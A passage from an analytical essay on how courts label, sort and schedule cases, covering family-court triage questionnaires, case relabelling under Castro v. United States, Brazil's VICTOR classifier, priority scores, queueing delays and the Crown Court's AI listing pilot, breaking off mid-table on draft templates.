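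Hearings also vary. Engstrom and colleagues describe housing courts where a commissioner calls each eviction case, sends the landlord and tenant into the hallway to negotiate, and enters their agreement as a judgment. In some of these courts, a judge appears only if the two sides cannot agree, to hold a trial that may last minutes. By some accounts, up to 90% of cases in certain family courts end without a judge's direct involvement. Some courts also separate motions that look substantive from those that look routine, and a judge or staff member may decide the routine-looking ones from the written filings alone.

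The right label can give a tenant access to help. In Las Vegas, tenants in eviction cases answer on a standard form, and staff screen the answers against eligibility criteria. The court then automatically schedules some tenants for a diversion programme. Such programmes combine mediation with payment assistance or social services. A tenant whose answer is misclassified could miss the programme without knowing that it existed.

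### Sorting families by conflict and violence

Family courts sort cases on more personal grounds than civil courts do, such as how much conflict they expect between the parents and whether one of them has been violent. They aim to spend little time on couples who mostly agree and to reach dangerous cases early. Ajmi and Davis (2025) estimate in *Modernizing Family Courts* that high-conflict cases make up 10–30% of family dockets and that 80–90% of litigants have no lawyer.

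Johnson County, Kansas, whose online questionnaire keeps litigants' answers from the judge, has three pathways. Pratt (2024), in *The Johnson County Family Law Triage Tool*, describes how they differ in speed:

- Low-touch cases go on a docket that the court holds twice a month.
- Medium-touch cases follow the ordinary procedure, with a hearing in 60 days.
- High-touch cases get a hearing within a week to ten days.

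Answers that indicate partner violence, danger to a child or high conflict put a case on the high-touch pathway.

*Rule 24. Family Court Triage*, from Kansas's Tenth Judicial District, requires both parties to complete the questionnaire. The party who did not start the case must do so either with a response or within 30 days of receiving the petition. A parent who later asks to change a parenting plan has to complete it again. The answers must stay out of the case file, and the court may shred them once it has assigned the pathway. Judge Keven O'Grady told Engstrom and colleagues that lawyers do not see the answers either, so that "nobody feels like they're getting prejudged".

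Destroying the screening answers only partly protects a parent from untested accusations. A judge who receives a high-touch case still knows that someone reported violence, danger to a child or high conflict, though not which. Destroying the answers also makes mistakes harder to trace. If a case involving violence ends up on the low-touch docket, nobody may be able to tell whether the victim answered "no", the victim misunderstood a question, or the program scored a "yes" wrongly.

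Misunderstandings are likely enough that the court asked for help with them. Pratt's law students watched twelve people use the tool, then recommended plainer language, a clearer explanation of what happens next, and more careful handling of sensitive subjects. Warren's *Building a court 'triage' line* (2024) reports that the court had earlier tried paper forms and a site built by an Australian vendor that went bankrupt soon after the launch. NCSC's *Court Innovations* mentions positive feedback from judges, staff and community service providers, but none of this evidence measures how many violent cases the tool misses.

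A victim may answer "no" out of fear that the other parent will find out, or because they don't think years of threats and control without physical injury count as "violence". If further questions about danger appear only after a first "yes", a single wrong "no" skips them all. In Johnson County, such a case could wait 60 days for a hearing instead of ten. On the low-touch pathway, a judge might approve a parenting plan that one parent had dictated to the other.

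Suppose that 200 of 1,000 divorces involve violence and the questionnaire identifies 85% of them. That is a respectable rate for a screening tool, but it leaves 30 dangerous cases among those the court has decided to watch less closely. If the tool also flags 10% of the other 800, 80 families get an urgent hearing they do not need. This takes judges' time but is much easier to correct than a missed case, so a court should accept many false alarms to avoid one missed case.

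There are other safeguards. The second parent's questionnaire may reveal what the first did not, and a victim can seek a protection order in a separate action, which Rule 24 exempts from triage. Staff can also check for existing orders. *The Progression of Family Justice Pathways*, an NCSC review, summarises a study of Connecticut, where the court directed more intensive services to families once it had identified violence. For example, counsellors recommended an issue-focused evaluation in 18.3% of cases with a protective order. The review describes these early results as encouraging, though the data were limited. But a court already knows about the violence when a protective order is in place, so the figures are weak evidence about families whose answers gave no sign of it.

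Use of such tools is spreading. Ajmi and Davis describe a portal whose questions cover conflict, complexity, partner violence and the risk of homicide, and report that experts have validated the questions internationally. In February 2026, the Superior Court in Yavapai County, Arizona, began using an online questionnaire in certain family cases where neither party has a lawyer (Yavapai County Superior Court, 2026). People without lawyers have the most to gain from a simpler procedure, but they have no adviser to notice that a case is on the wrong pathway.

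### The evidence for faster pathways

The best-documented success is Alaska's Early Resolution Program, where a staff attorney rather than software sorts the cases. The attorney reads every newly contested divorce and custody case in Anchorage in which neither side has a lawyer, and looks up both parties' other court cases. *Early Resolution Triage Program for Family Cases Increases Efficiency without Reducing Satisfaction* (Shack, 2020) reports that the attorney generally screens out cases with current or serious domestic violence, a pending child-abuse case or issues that need formal findings of fact. The remaining couples get volunteer lawyers, a mediator or a settlement judge at a single hearing about three weeks later. About 80% leave with everything resolved and the final papers in hand.

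Marz (2016), in *Faster, Cheaper & As Satisfying*, compared 299 cases that settled in the programme from 2011 to 2013 with cases from before it existed. To find comparable cases, she took a random sample of 392 from 2007 to 2009 and applied the programme's screening to each file as it stood when the defendant answered. The programme would have accepted 228 of them. Those cases took an average of 172 days from the defendant's answer to the end of the case, compared with 50 days for cases in the programme. Within two years, parties in the programme filed 0.18 motions per case to change the result, compared with 0.22 in the older cases, but the difference was not statistically significant.

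Screening the older files in the same way was a careful choice, but the comparison still favours the programme because it leaves out the fifth of couples who tried it and did not settle. If each of them spent 50 days on the attempt and then another 172 on the ordinary track, the average for everyone would be about 84 days. That is still about half the old figure, so the gain in speed is probably real.

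The savings are less certain. Marz estimated the cost per case at $235 in the programme and $1,591 for a typical divorce or custody case, but typical cases include some that the programme would have rejected as too difficult. The later journal version, Marz's *Faster and as Satisfying* (2019), measures staff steps and time instead of cost. Shack reports the result as 4 hours of processing per case, compared with more than 17.

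People may have filed few motions to change the outcome because they were satisfied, as Marz suggests, but some parents may have been too afraid or exhausted to file. The programme also provided free legal help and a prompt hearing, so the study cannot isolate the effect of the sorting. A court that uses the questionnaire without providing lawyers should not expect the same results. Marz also works for the court system she evaluated and has since become its administrative director.

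Other results are similar but smaller or less detailed. The NCSC review reports that in Massachusetts, family cases that had returned to court after an earlier judgment took a median of 146 days on the new pathways and 162 days off them. England and Wales piloted child-focused courts, a model that also relies on people. The UK government's *Children to get swifter justice as new family court approach expands nationally* credits the pilot with resolving cases seven and a half months sooner.

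Faster processing can also come with worse results. *Does reducing case processing time reduce recidivism?* examined a fast-track criminal court in Salt Lake City, comparing defendants matched on their characteristics. Cases there finished sooner, but the defendants reoffended significantly more often than those on the ordinary track. A court that measured only processing time would have counted the programme as a success. The finding may not apply to divorce cases, and matching cannot rule out every difference between the groups.

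### When a court changes the label

Courts sometimes relabel a filing to help the person who filed it. If a prisoner without a lawyer gives a motion the wrong title, a federal judge may treat it as the kind of motion that fits its contents, so that a good argument does not fail on a technicality. In *Castro v. United States* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed a case in which such relabeling had caused a prisoner to lose a later claim.

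Federal prisoners can challenge a conviction or sentence by filing a motion under section 2255. A first motion needs no permission, but for any later one, an appeals court must certify that it rests on strong new evidence of innocence or on a new rule of law (Eleventh Circuit, 2023). A claim that could have succeeded in a first motion may therefore have no chance in a second.

In 1994, Hernan O'Ryan Castro, who had no lawyer, asked for a new trial under Rule 33 of the criminal rules. The government replied that his arguments fitted section 2255 better. The district judge rejected them on the merits. The judge mostly called the filing a Rule 33 motion but twice also called it a section 2255 motion. Castro appealed without objecting to the new label, and lost. In 1997, he filed what he called a section 2255 motion, which included a new claim that his lawyer had been ineffective. The district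 court decided this was his second such motion and dismissed it because he had no permission to file it.

The Supreme Court sided with Castro. Before relabelling a self-represented prisoner's filing as a first section 2255 motion, a court must tell the prisoner of its plan, warn that any later motion will face the restrictions, and let the prisoner withdraw the filing or add every claim that belongs in it. If the court skips these steps, the relabelled motion does not count as the first. The government argued that Castro should have challenged the label on appeal, but the Court answered that a prisoner who has had no warning cannot make an informed decision about appealing.

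Justice Scalia agreed with the result but thought the rule gave judges too much freedom. Under it, prisoners cannot insist on a ruling on the motion they filed, and the rule does not limit when a court may relabel a motion. He regarded relabeling as an exceptional step in a system where the parties are supposed to frame their own cases.

Judges do not always give the warnings. In *Scotton v. United States* (FindLaw), a district court relabelled two of a prisoner's motions and skipped all three steps both times, although the Eleventh Circuit treats the rule as "categorical and mandatory".

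*Castro* concerns only one kind of relabelling by judges, but a classifier could create the same problem. If trained to classify filings by content, it might docket a "motion for a new trial" as a section 2255 motion because the arguments are typical of one. If the prisoner filed a section 2255 motion years later, a clerk or another program would see the earlier one on the docket and mark the new one as the second. Under *Castro*, the old label should not count against the prisoner, but someone would have to open the old file to discover that no judge had given a warning.

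No published account of a court's classifier appears to describe a notice of this kind. Florida's duty to notify filers covers only the correction queue. The Hillsborough County order tells defendants which deadlines apply, but it does not explain that another label would have led to different deadlines or invite them to contest the label. Johnson County asks people questions before sorting their cases, which is better than relabelling the cases without telling them, but Pratt's recommendations suggest that some people do not understand what their answers will lead to.

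A useful notice would briefly state the old label, the new label, the practical difference between them and the deadline for objecting. Courts need to send one when a new label shortens a deadline, removes a hearing or uses up a right, but not for minor corrections such as moving a change-of-address filing to a different heading. A program could use a fixed list to detect the changes that require notice and hold those filings for a judge.

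### Matching appeals to themes in Brazil

At Brazil's Supreme Federal Court, the label given to an appeal can determine whether the court considers it individually. The court hears constitutional appeals only on questions that matter beyond the parties, a requirement called "general repercussion". It gives each such question a numbered theme, and its ruling on the theme governs other appeals that raise the same question. An appeal that matches a theme can go back to the lower court, which applies the ruling or waits for one.

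In 2018, the court launched VICTOR, a classifier developed with the University of Brasília, to suggest themes for incoming appeals. Rodrigo Canalli, the former head of the court's AI office, puts its accuracy above 80% in the interview *Entrevista com o Professor Rodrigo Canalli sobre Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário* (2026). Two teams of staff review every suggestion, and VICTOR never makes the final decision.

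If VICTOR's accuracy is close to 80%, about one suggestion in five is wrong, so the reviewers matter a great deal. A single accuracy figure also counts two kinds of mistake equally, though their effects are very different. When VICTOR overlooks a theme, the appeal stays at the court and takes up time unnecessarily. When it suggests a theme that doesn't fit and staff accept it, the appeal returns to a court that may apply a ruling on someone else's question. The person appealing then has to show that the case is different, without the hearing they sought.

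Themes can be hard to tell apart even for specialists. Brazil's Superior Court of Justice, the highest court for most non-constitutional federal law, uses a similar system for repetitive appeals. *GLARE* (2024), a study of software for matching appeals to that court's themes, notes that a typical theme is a single paragraph of about 36 words. The descriptions of themes 568 and 569 begin identically, because both concern how to count a limitation period that runs after a lawsuit has begun. Matching an appeal to a theme can suspend the appeal or send it back. The software therefore gives staff a short list of candidate themes instead of a single answer. Using the list takes staff longer, but it makes clear that they have a choice to make.

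VICTOR is still in use, and the Supreme Federal Court's own staff now maintain it. Barroso and Mello (2025), in *Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário*, list VICTOR, RAFA, VitorIA and MARIA as the court's four main AI tools. RAFA labels cases by the United Nations' development goals. MARIA is a newer generative tool, built with Microsoft and the consultancy EloGroup on a language model from Meta.

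VitorIA may have the most influence on procedure, because it groups cases with similar texts and can thereby help to create new labels, while VICTOR applies existing ones. Once the court has created a group, new cases on the same subject join it automatically. According to Canalli, the court has already used these groups to identify new questions of general repercussion, and a new theme may affect thousands of appeals. Canalli argues that grouping makes decisions more consistent, because one member of staff can handle similar cases that would once have gone to several people. This is a benefit provided that the cases are alike in law as well as in wording.

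### How often the recorded label is wrong

Canalli also notes that such systems are difficult to train because courts struggle to establish the "ground truth", the correct answers against which to judge the software. Judges disagree about what precedents mean, and legal language is ambiguous. A classifier trained on past labels also reproduces the mistakes and habits of the people who assigned them.

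In American federal courts, a lawyer who files a civil case must label it with exactly one "nature of suit" code, from a list that had ninety entries in 2017. Researchers compared nearly 2,500 complaints with the codes the lawyers had chosen. In employment discrimination and intellectual property cases, the codes summarised the complaints very well. In many contract, injury and property cases, the codes did not match the contents, and mismatches became more common as the number and variety of claims in a complaint increased.

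Not every inconsistency is an error. A complaint with four different claims has no single correct code, so the lawyer has to leave something out. The injured driver's case would pose this problem if she sued the brake manufacturer for both negligence and breach of warranty. The U.S. Courts' *Civil Nature of Suit Code Descriptions* (2026) assign a defective-product case to contract law if it rests "primarily" on matters such as breach of warranty, and to torts if it primarily alleges personal injury. Her case fairly clearly belongs under torts, but if the defect had ruined her car and barely hurt her, two careful lawyers could choose different codes.

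In the federal courts, these codes mainly affect statistics, research and the allocation of resources, including judgeships, so a wrong code seldom changes a case's procedure. In a court like Hillsborough County's, where the lawyer's choice also sets the case's track, equally unreliable codes would directly affect the parties.

The effect of wrong labels on a model depends on whether the errors follow a pattern. Suppose a court has only two categories and lawyers choose the wrong one at random in 10% of cases. A classifier that is right 95% of the time would match the recorded label in only 86% of cases (85.5% where both are right and 0.5% where both are wrong), so it would look less accurate than it is. Random errors tend to cancel out in training if there are enough examples.

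Labeling errors do more damage when they follow a pattern. If claimants' lawyers regularly choose the label with the faster track for a certain type of dispute, a model trained on those records learns to assign it. The model could score 100% when tested against the same records and still be wrong in every case where the lawyers were, so the test would not reveal these errors. The court would apply one group's tactical choice to everyone, including claimants who would have chosen differently. To find such errors, a court must have people relabel a sample of cases from the complaints, without seeing the recorded labels.

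The study of the federal codes proposed that lawyers should label each claim in a complaint separately, and that software should then group similar cases. A model would have much better data to learn from, because a lawyer could record both negligence and breach of warranty instead of choosing between them. A court with pathways would still need a rule for assigning each case to one, since a case with one simple claim and one complex claim can follow only one timetable.

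## How the order of the queue affects results

After a case has been labelled and assigned to a pathway, the court still has to set a hearing date. Within the pathway's deadlines, it can schedule cases by order of arrival, by urgency, or by how well they fit gaps in the calendar. When a court has more cases than hearing time, moving one case forward delays others, and the delay may change how some of them end.

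### How a priority score is built

A priority score reduces the facts of a case to a number, and the court hears the cases with the highest numbers first. The score's designers must choose which facts count, how much weight each gets, and whether cases above some cut-off go into a separate, faster queue. The design also needs an ageing rule, which raises the score of a case that has waited a long time. Without one, a steady supply of urgent cases could keep a minor case waiting forever.

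Suppose a court scores cases from 0 to 1 on seriousness and on the harm that delay would do, then ranks them by a weighted average of the two. A burglary caught on camera gets 0.9 for seriousness and 0.2 for harm from delay. An assault that only an 85-year-old witness saw gets 0.5 and 0.8. If seriousness carries 70% of the weight, the burglary scores 0.69 and the assault 0.59, so the burglary goes first. If seriousness carries 40%, the assault scores 0.68 and the burglary 0.48, so the assault goes first. Neither order is a mistake, because choosing the weights is a judgment about which factor matters more.

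*A Comprehensive Framework for Efficient Court Case Management and Prioritization* (2025) proposes a scoring system for India, whose courts have about 52 million pending cases. A regression model, which is a formula fitted to data, combines a case's age, severity, legal provisions and priority level into a single weight. An advocate or court registrar enters the priority level as "Urgent", "Medium" or "Ordinary", and every advocate has a reason to enter "Urgent". Advocates and judges advised on how much each section of the criminal codes should count, but litigants apparently had no say.

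The design also sets separate daily quotas for new and returning cases. In the paper's example, a court hears 100 cases a day, 50 new and 50 returning for another hearing. A high score therefore helps a case only against others of the same type. If 60 new cases arrived each day, the queue of new cases would grow by ten a day even if slots for returning cases went unused.

In the paper's illustration, a minor assault case with a weight of 0.50 gets a hearing on 15 September, two weeks after a contract claim with a lower weight of 0.45. The quota may explain this order, because the contract claim is new and the assault case has already had two hearings, so they would compete for different slots. The paper's explanation is that the assault is less serious than murder or cheating, but that does not explain why it comes after a contract claim.

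For ageing, the system periodically checks for cases that have waited beyond a set limit and multiplies their weight by a fixed number. If that number were 1.5, the contract claim would rise from 0.45 to 0.675, still behind a divorce at 0.70. If the system multiplied the weight again at the next check, the claim would reach 1.01 and overtake a murder case at 0.95 that had not yet passed the limit. So whether a programmer applies the multiplier once or repeatedly could determine which case a judge hears first.

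Nobody has shown that the framework works in a court. Its developers tested it on 10,000 invented cases and report precision of 99.8% and recall of 99.4%, meaning that the model made few false identifications and missed few cases. Because the cases were invented, these figures mainly show that the model can recover patterns the developers put in the data. The developers plan a pilot in a regional court.

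A tool can influence the order of work without ranking anyone. *Reducing Pendency, Preventing Misuse* (Pathak, 2026) describes an assistant for Indian court registries that flags filings with missing annexures or signs of duplication and leaves every decision to a clerk. In a simulation of 2,400 filings, it raised the share that the registry handled without avoidable work for a judge from 63% to 79%. Simple rules alone raised it to 66%. Much of the remaining gain came from adding a log of reasons and a plain-language explanation sheet, which can help only by changing how clerks behave. The simulation contained no clerks, so that part of the gain must reflect its assumptions.

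Cut-offs have a harsher effect at a court that can decline cases, such as Colombia's Constitutional Court. That court uses PretorIA to screen petitions for set criteria, and two of its judges select which cases to review. A 1991 decree lets them do so without giving reasons. The court receives roughly 600,000 petitions a year, so if the judges selected 600, it would review about one in 1,000.

If the court does not select a petition, the lower court's ruling stands. So when PretorIA fails to detect that a petition meets a criterion, the petitioner loses a chance of review rather than just waiting longer for it. The judges still make the selection, and Colombia's ombudsman can ask the court to take a case it has passed over, but someone has to notice the case first. But a search that applies the same criteria to every petition may well find cases that hurried staff would miss.

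### What a place in the queue is worth

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, can show how much an urgent label shortens a case's wait. In a simple example, one judge is busy 95% of the time, spending 45% on urgent cases and 50% on ordinary ones. Cases arrive at random. Handling times follow an exponential distribution, which means that many cases are short and a few are very long. The judge takes urgent cases first but never interrupts a case under way. Waits are measured in units of the average handling time.

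An urgent case first waits for the judge to finish the current case, which takes 0.95 units on average. (The judge is busy 95% of the time, and with exponential handling times the expected remainder of a case is always one full unit.) It then waits for the urgent cases ahead of it. If the average urgent wait is U, the urgent work already in line averages 0.45U, by a standard result called Little's law. Hence:

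U = 0.95 + 0.45U, so U = 0.95 / 0.55 ≈ 1.7

An ordinary case waits for the same things, and also for the ordinary cases ahead of it and any urgent cases that arrive in the meantime. If its average wait is O:

O = 0.95 + 0.45U + 0.50O + 0.45O, so O = U / 0.05 ≈ 34.5

Under first come, first served, every case would wait 0.95 / 0.05 = 19 units. An urgent case marked as ordinary waits 20 times as long as it should, and nearly twice as long as it would in a court with no priorities.

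The factor of 20 depends only on how busy the judge is. It equals 1 divided by the share of time the judge is free, which is 5% in this example.

| Urgent load | Ordinary load | Urgent wait | Ordinary wait | First come, first served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 35% | 1.5 | 7.3 | 4 |
| 45% | 50% | 1.7 | 34.5 | 19 |
| 80% | 15% | 4.8 | 95 | 19 |
| 45% | 54% | 1.8 | 180 | 99 |

At a load of 80%, an urgent case wrongly marked ordinary waits five times as long as it should, and at 99% it waits a hundred times as long. Triage errors therefore add the most delay in the courts that most need triage. If advocates succeed in getting most cases marked urgent, as in the third row, both the urgent cases and the few still marked ordinary wait almost three times as long as in the second row.

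A court's own statistics could hide such mistakes. Suppose staff mark 2% of urgent cases as ordinary. The average wait for all urgent cases, including the mislabelled ones, rises from 1.7 units to 2.3. But the average for cases labelled urgent falls very slightly, because fewer cases compete for the fast queue, so a report that grouped cases by label would show a small improvement.

Unlike this model, real courts have several judges and fix dates in advance, and many of their cases settle while waiting. The numbers therefore can't be used to predict waits in any particular court, but the pattern should hold wherever judges have little spare time. If a court takes in more work than it can finish, the queue of ordinary cases keeps growing, so the model gives no stable waiting time for them. Urgent cases would still wait less than two units, so the court could meet its targets for them while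 its other cases waited longer and longer.

### When the wait decides the case

Suppose the judge in the model handles emergency housing applications, which take an hour each on average, and sits for six hours a day. A tenant asks the court to stop a lockout that is five working days away. On average, her application waits less than two hours if it is labelled urgent and nearly six working days if it is labelled ordinary, by which time the landlord has changed the locks. If the judge heard applications in the order they arrived, hers would wait about three days and be heard before the lockout.

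A judge may later agree that the tenant's eviction was unlawful and award her money, but she is unlikely to get the flat back if another family has moved in. The court may even dismiss her application because there is no longer a lockout to stop, and its records would then contain no ruling on whether the eviction was lawful.

In custody disputes, delay can change the correct decision. A child who has spent a year with one parent may have settled into a new school, so a parent who would have won at a prompt hearing may rightly lose at a later one. Under the 1980 Hague Convention on international child abduction, a court must generally return an abducted child if the case began within a year of the abduction. When the case began later, the court may refuse if the child has settled. Time the case spends in the court's queue doesn't count toward the year. Ordinary custody disputes usually have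 no rule that excludes this time.

The strongest quantitative evidence concerns criminal defendants in jail. *The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment* (Dobbie, Goldin and Yang, 2018) studies Philadelphia and Miami-Dade County, where defendants are assigned to bail judges largely by chance. Some of these judges release far more people than others, so the study could compare similar defendants who got strict or lenient judges. Release before trial reduced the chance of conviction by 14 percentage points; about 58% of detained defendants were convicted. Most of the difference came from guilty pleas, which fell by about 11 points.

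The likely reason is that detention weakens a defendant's bargaining power. A detained defendant who faces 60 days in jail if convicted, and whose trial is 90 days away, can often go home sooner by pleading guilty than by winning at trial. If the trial were ten days away, the same defendant might fight the charge. The study supports the idea that waiting in jail leads to guilty pleas, but it compared detention with release rather than long waits with short ones, so it doesn't show how many fewer defendants would plead guilty if a court moved detained defendants up the queue. Its estimates also apply only to defendants whom some bail judges would release and others would detain.

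A long queue can also affect people who are not in it. In *Lightened Scrutiny* (2011), the legal scholar Bert Huang studied the effects of a surge of immigration appeals that began in 2002. The surge raised the caseloads of two American federal appeals courts, the Second and Ninth Circuits, by more than 40%, and barely affected the others. Huang looked at ordinary civil appeals, unrelated to immigration, and found that the two courts became less likely to reverse the lower court's decision, relative to the other courts.

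Huang infers that judges short of time deferred more to the rulings under review. A change in which civil cases people appealed could account for some of the difference, but it would have to have happened in those two circuits at the same time as the surge. If Huang is right, a triage system can help litigants in every other category by clearing one category quickly, or harm them by neglecting one that is growing. Studies that follow only the sorted cases would miss both effects.

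### The order of hearings within a day

The best-known study of hearing order suggests that prisoners are more likely to get a favorable ruling soon after the judge has taken a break. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) examined 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges, most of them on requests for parole. The judges took two food breaks a day. They ruled for the prisoner about 65% of the time at the start of each session, but the rate fell to nearly zero by the end of the session and returned to about 65% after the break. Danziger and colleagues suggested that making repeated decisions tired the judges, who then chose the easier option of leaving the prisoner's situation unchanged.

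That explanation works only if the cases before a break resemble those after it. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) interviewed people involved in the hearings and found that the order was not random. The board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and prisoners without lawyers usually went last. Those prisoners won 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with lawyers. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained after they accounted for legal representation.

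Another problem, which Andreas Glöckner (2016) identified, is that favourable rulings took longer, about seven minutes on average against five for unfavourable ones. If judges avoid starting a case that looks long when a break is near, the last cases in a session will mostly be quick refusals. Glöckner's simulations showed that this alone could produce a sizeable part of the decline in favourable rulings. Fatigue may still play some role, but a fall from 65% to almost nothing is much too large to attribute to hunger.

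The dispute matters for software because a scheduling program can produce the same pattern. If it fills the last half-hour before lunch with the cases it predicts will be shortest, success rates will fall towards lunchtime even if the judges are consistent. Anyone who studies such a court needs to know how the program ordered the list.

The evidence from American asylum courts is more convincing, and the effect is much smaller. In *Decision Making Under the Gambler's Fallacy*, Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016) analysed about 150,000 asylum decisions and found that judges were up to 3.3 percentage points less likely to grant asylum if they had granted it in the previous case. They attribute this to a mistaken feeling that strong cases should not come in a row, much as gamblers expect red after a run of black. They estimate that about 2% of decisions would have gone the other way if the previous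 case had been different.

Judges were less likely to grant a case after granting the previous one. Scheduling is unlikely to have caused this by accident, because grouping similar cases would tend to make consecutive grants more likely. The effect was stronger when consecutive cases were alike or close together in time, and weaker among experienced judges. A court that plans to hear similar cases in batches therefore has reason to check whether the decisions within each batch depend on the order of the cases.

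### Listing cases in the Crown Court

The Crown Court, which tries the more serious criminal cases in England and Wales, will soon be a test of these ideas. According to GB News' *David Lammy to roll out 'AI legal assistants'*, its backlog has passed 80,000 cases, up from 38,108 in 2019, and about 2,600 trials have no date before 2028. Each court has traditionally listed (scheduled) cases in its own way.

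Sir Brian Leveson, who reviewed the criminal courts for the government, recommended something close to a priority score. As the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Judicial Response to the Independent Review of the Criminal Courts* (2026) records, Leveson wanted a definitive list of factors, an objective weighting for each, and a design that could readily become a digital tool. The judges chose tiers instead. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Practice Direction on Listing in the Criminal Courts* (2026), in force since 1 October, requires a judge to place each Crown Court case in one of seven. Three are for special categories, such as terrorism. The other four depend on what the direction calls "the human impact of delay":

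- Tier 1 is for cases that involve a death or a highly vulnerable victim, witness or defendant.
- Tier 2 includes cases that rest on the memory of ordinary witnesses, and trials expected to last more than five days.
- Tier 3 covers other cases with ordinary witnesses.
- Tier 4 covers cases that rest mainly on documents or on evidence from police officers.

Cases in Tiers 1 and 2 should normally get a fixed trial date, while those in Tiers 3 and 4 normally get a flexible one, which can move within a period of up to a week. Under this scheme, the assault with the elderly witness would rank above the burglary on camera, because delay would not weaken the footage. The Indian framework scores severity separately and might well reverse that order.

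Custody is one factor in assigning a tier, but it does not decide the tier by itself. A defendant in jail on a drug charge that depends on police evidence could therefore be in Tier 4. The findings from Philadelphia and Miami suggest that such a defendant would feel pressure to plead guilty. Defendants have some protection because courts must try to hold the trial within the legal limits on pre-trial custody, and English bail law differs from the American cash bail system. Still, the guilty-plea rate among detained defendants in Tier 4 would be worth monitoring.

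The ageing rules rely on judgment. If a trial slips beyond the date the court first had in mind, the extra delay counts towards its priority. If the court runs out of time to start a trial, staff cannot just pick a new date. The case must go back to a judge, who considers whether to give it higher priority. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Guidance for Practitioners* (2026) adds that priority is not an automatic "bumping" system. Senior judges can also step in when a category of case suffers exceptional delay, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *National Listing Framework (Guidance No. 3)*. Relying on judgment is more flexible than using a fixed multiplier but harder to check, because two judges may treat the same delay differently.

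The practice direction allows courts to set up "Short Trial Courts" for short cases with a realistic prospect of ending without a full trial, and to list these cases earlier than their tier would suggest. Blitz courts group similar cases over a short period. UK Parliament's *Court Modernisation* (2026), a ministerial statement from February, announced plans for them in London from April, starting with assaults on emergency workers. Irish Legal News reported that the approach is meant to encourage earlier guilty pleas.

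An early trial date can lead to a guilty plea for good reasons. A guilty defendant on bail who has been waiting for witnesses to lose interest may plead guilty if the trial is next month. But an innocent defendant whose lawyer has had little time to prepare may also plead guilty, and both pleas would count as successes in the statistics. The asylum findings are only partly relevant to Blitz courts, because juries decide guilt in most Crown Court trials and a jury normally hears one case. However, a single judge may sentence a series of people for similar offences.

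The February statement announced that pilots of an AI listing tool had begun at the Crown Courts in Preston and Isleworth, to give listing officers better information about how long cases are likely to take. The New Law Journal reported that the tool, called J-AI, draws on technology from the National Health Service and that the government would introduce it nationally if the pilot succeeded. In a speech reported by the Law Gazette, the Lady Chief Justice, Baroness Carr, suggested that such tools could predict which trials would overrun or fail to go ahead, and in the longer term identify cases that deserve priority. By June, the plans also included identifying cases that are ready for trial and grouping similar hearings, according to the Ministry of Justice's *AI tech ambition to deliver smarter justice for victims*.

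Predicting the length of a trial can change the order of the queue, even though it seems a purely administrative task. Suppose one courtroom has a ten-day trial and five two-day trials waiting. If the long trial goes first, the six cases wait 11.7 days on average. If it goes last, the average falls to 5 days, but the long trial waits 10 days. A court under pressure to cut its average wait therefore has a reason to hear short cases first, and a tool that predicts length makes them easier to find.

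The practice direction has the opposite effect, since an estimate of more than five days puts a case in Tier 2. A case with only police evidence and a five-day estimate belongs in Tier 4 and would normally get a flexible date, but a six-day estimate would put it in Tier 2, where it would normally get a fixed one. The parties supply the estimates, and the judge, not software, allocates the tier. But if judges come to rely on J-AI's predictions, a one-day error could move a case by two tiers.

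A case is "trial-ready" only when both the prosecution and the defence are ready, and a defendant whose lawyer is overstretched may look less ready than one with a large legal team. If the tool learned to judge readiness by whether paperwork arrived on time, it could send the defendant with the overstretched lawyer to the back of the queue, regardless of how the delay would affect the people involved.

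The practice direction classes listing as a judicial function because decisions about timing and priority affect fairness. A tool that proposes which cases to list therefore contributes to a judicial decision, even if a judge makes the decision. The Ministry of Justice has stressed that AI will play no role in judicial decision-making, Scottish Legal News reported in June, but the judges' wording is more accurate. Their July response to Leveson describes work to explore AI that would "assist judges, supported by listing officers, to make listing decisions". The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, issued in October, accepts AI that supports judicial decisions without replacing them.

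No results from the pilots appear to have been published by early December 2026. Sarah Sackman, the courts minister, tried the tool and called it "seriously exciting", but her reaction is not evidence of its effect on delays or outcomes. The Ministry of Justice's *Technology to bolster justice for victims as government responds to Leveson* (2026), a press release from October, reports a record backlog and announces money for video hearings and case coordinators, but gives no figures for J-AI. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, has asked for an evaluation of the Crown Court AI pilots and publication of the outcomes, according to the Law Gazette.

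A before-and-after comparison at Preston and Isleworth would not isolate the software's effect. Since the pilots began, the government has lifted the cap on Crown Court sitting days, and the new tiers have taken effect. Either change could shorten waits even without the software. Comparing the two courts with similar ones that lack the tool would separate its effect from the national changes, provided that the comparison covered guilty pleas and waits in each tier as well as the average delay.

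## How suggested templates and drafts affect rulings

A case may already have a draft order attached when a judge takes it up. In simple systems, the case-type label that determined the case's pathway also determines the draft. The judge can reject the draft, but it can still make one result much quicker to reach than another and influence the judge's view of the case before they have read the file.

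### From label to draft

Case-management systems typically keep their templates, the prewritten texts for orders and rulings, in a lookup table. Each row links a template to a case-type label, a stage of the case and sometimes a further condition, such as "no answer on the docket". When a case meets the conditions, the system copies the template and fills in details from the court's records, such as the parties' names, the date of service, the sum claimed, interest and costs. Some templates have paragraphs that appear only in certain cases. The draft then joins a list of documents awaiting signature. A language model can write the order from the filings instead, but the court or its supplier still has to decide which instructions to give it for each kind of case.

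Earlier mistakes carry over into the draft. If the cardholder's answer is misfiled, for example, no answer appears on the docket, so the system offers a default judgment with every name and sum correct. The choice of template can also affect what a clerk notices. A "debt collection" template might have a line for the date of the last payment, which would prompt a clerk to notice that the $2,200 debt is too old, but an "other contract" template might not have that line.

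A draft also changes how long each result takes. Suppose a judge has six hours for 100 applications for default judgment, each with a draft judgment for the claimant attached. Reading a file and signing the draft takes two minutes. Refusing takes 22, because the judge has to write an order explaining what is wrong. Signing everything would take 200 minutes, which leaves enough time to refuse eight instead. If 15 are defective, the judge has to sign or postpone seven of them, even after spotting every defect. A template for refusals that took four minutes to complete would let the judge refuse all 15 and finish about two hours early.

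Courts can give judges three kinds of prepared text, which affect the result in different ways:

| Prepared text | Example in the $2,200 claim | What the judge still has to do | How it can affect the result |
|---|---|---|---|
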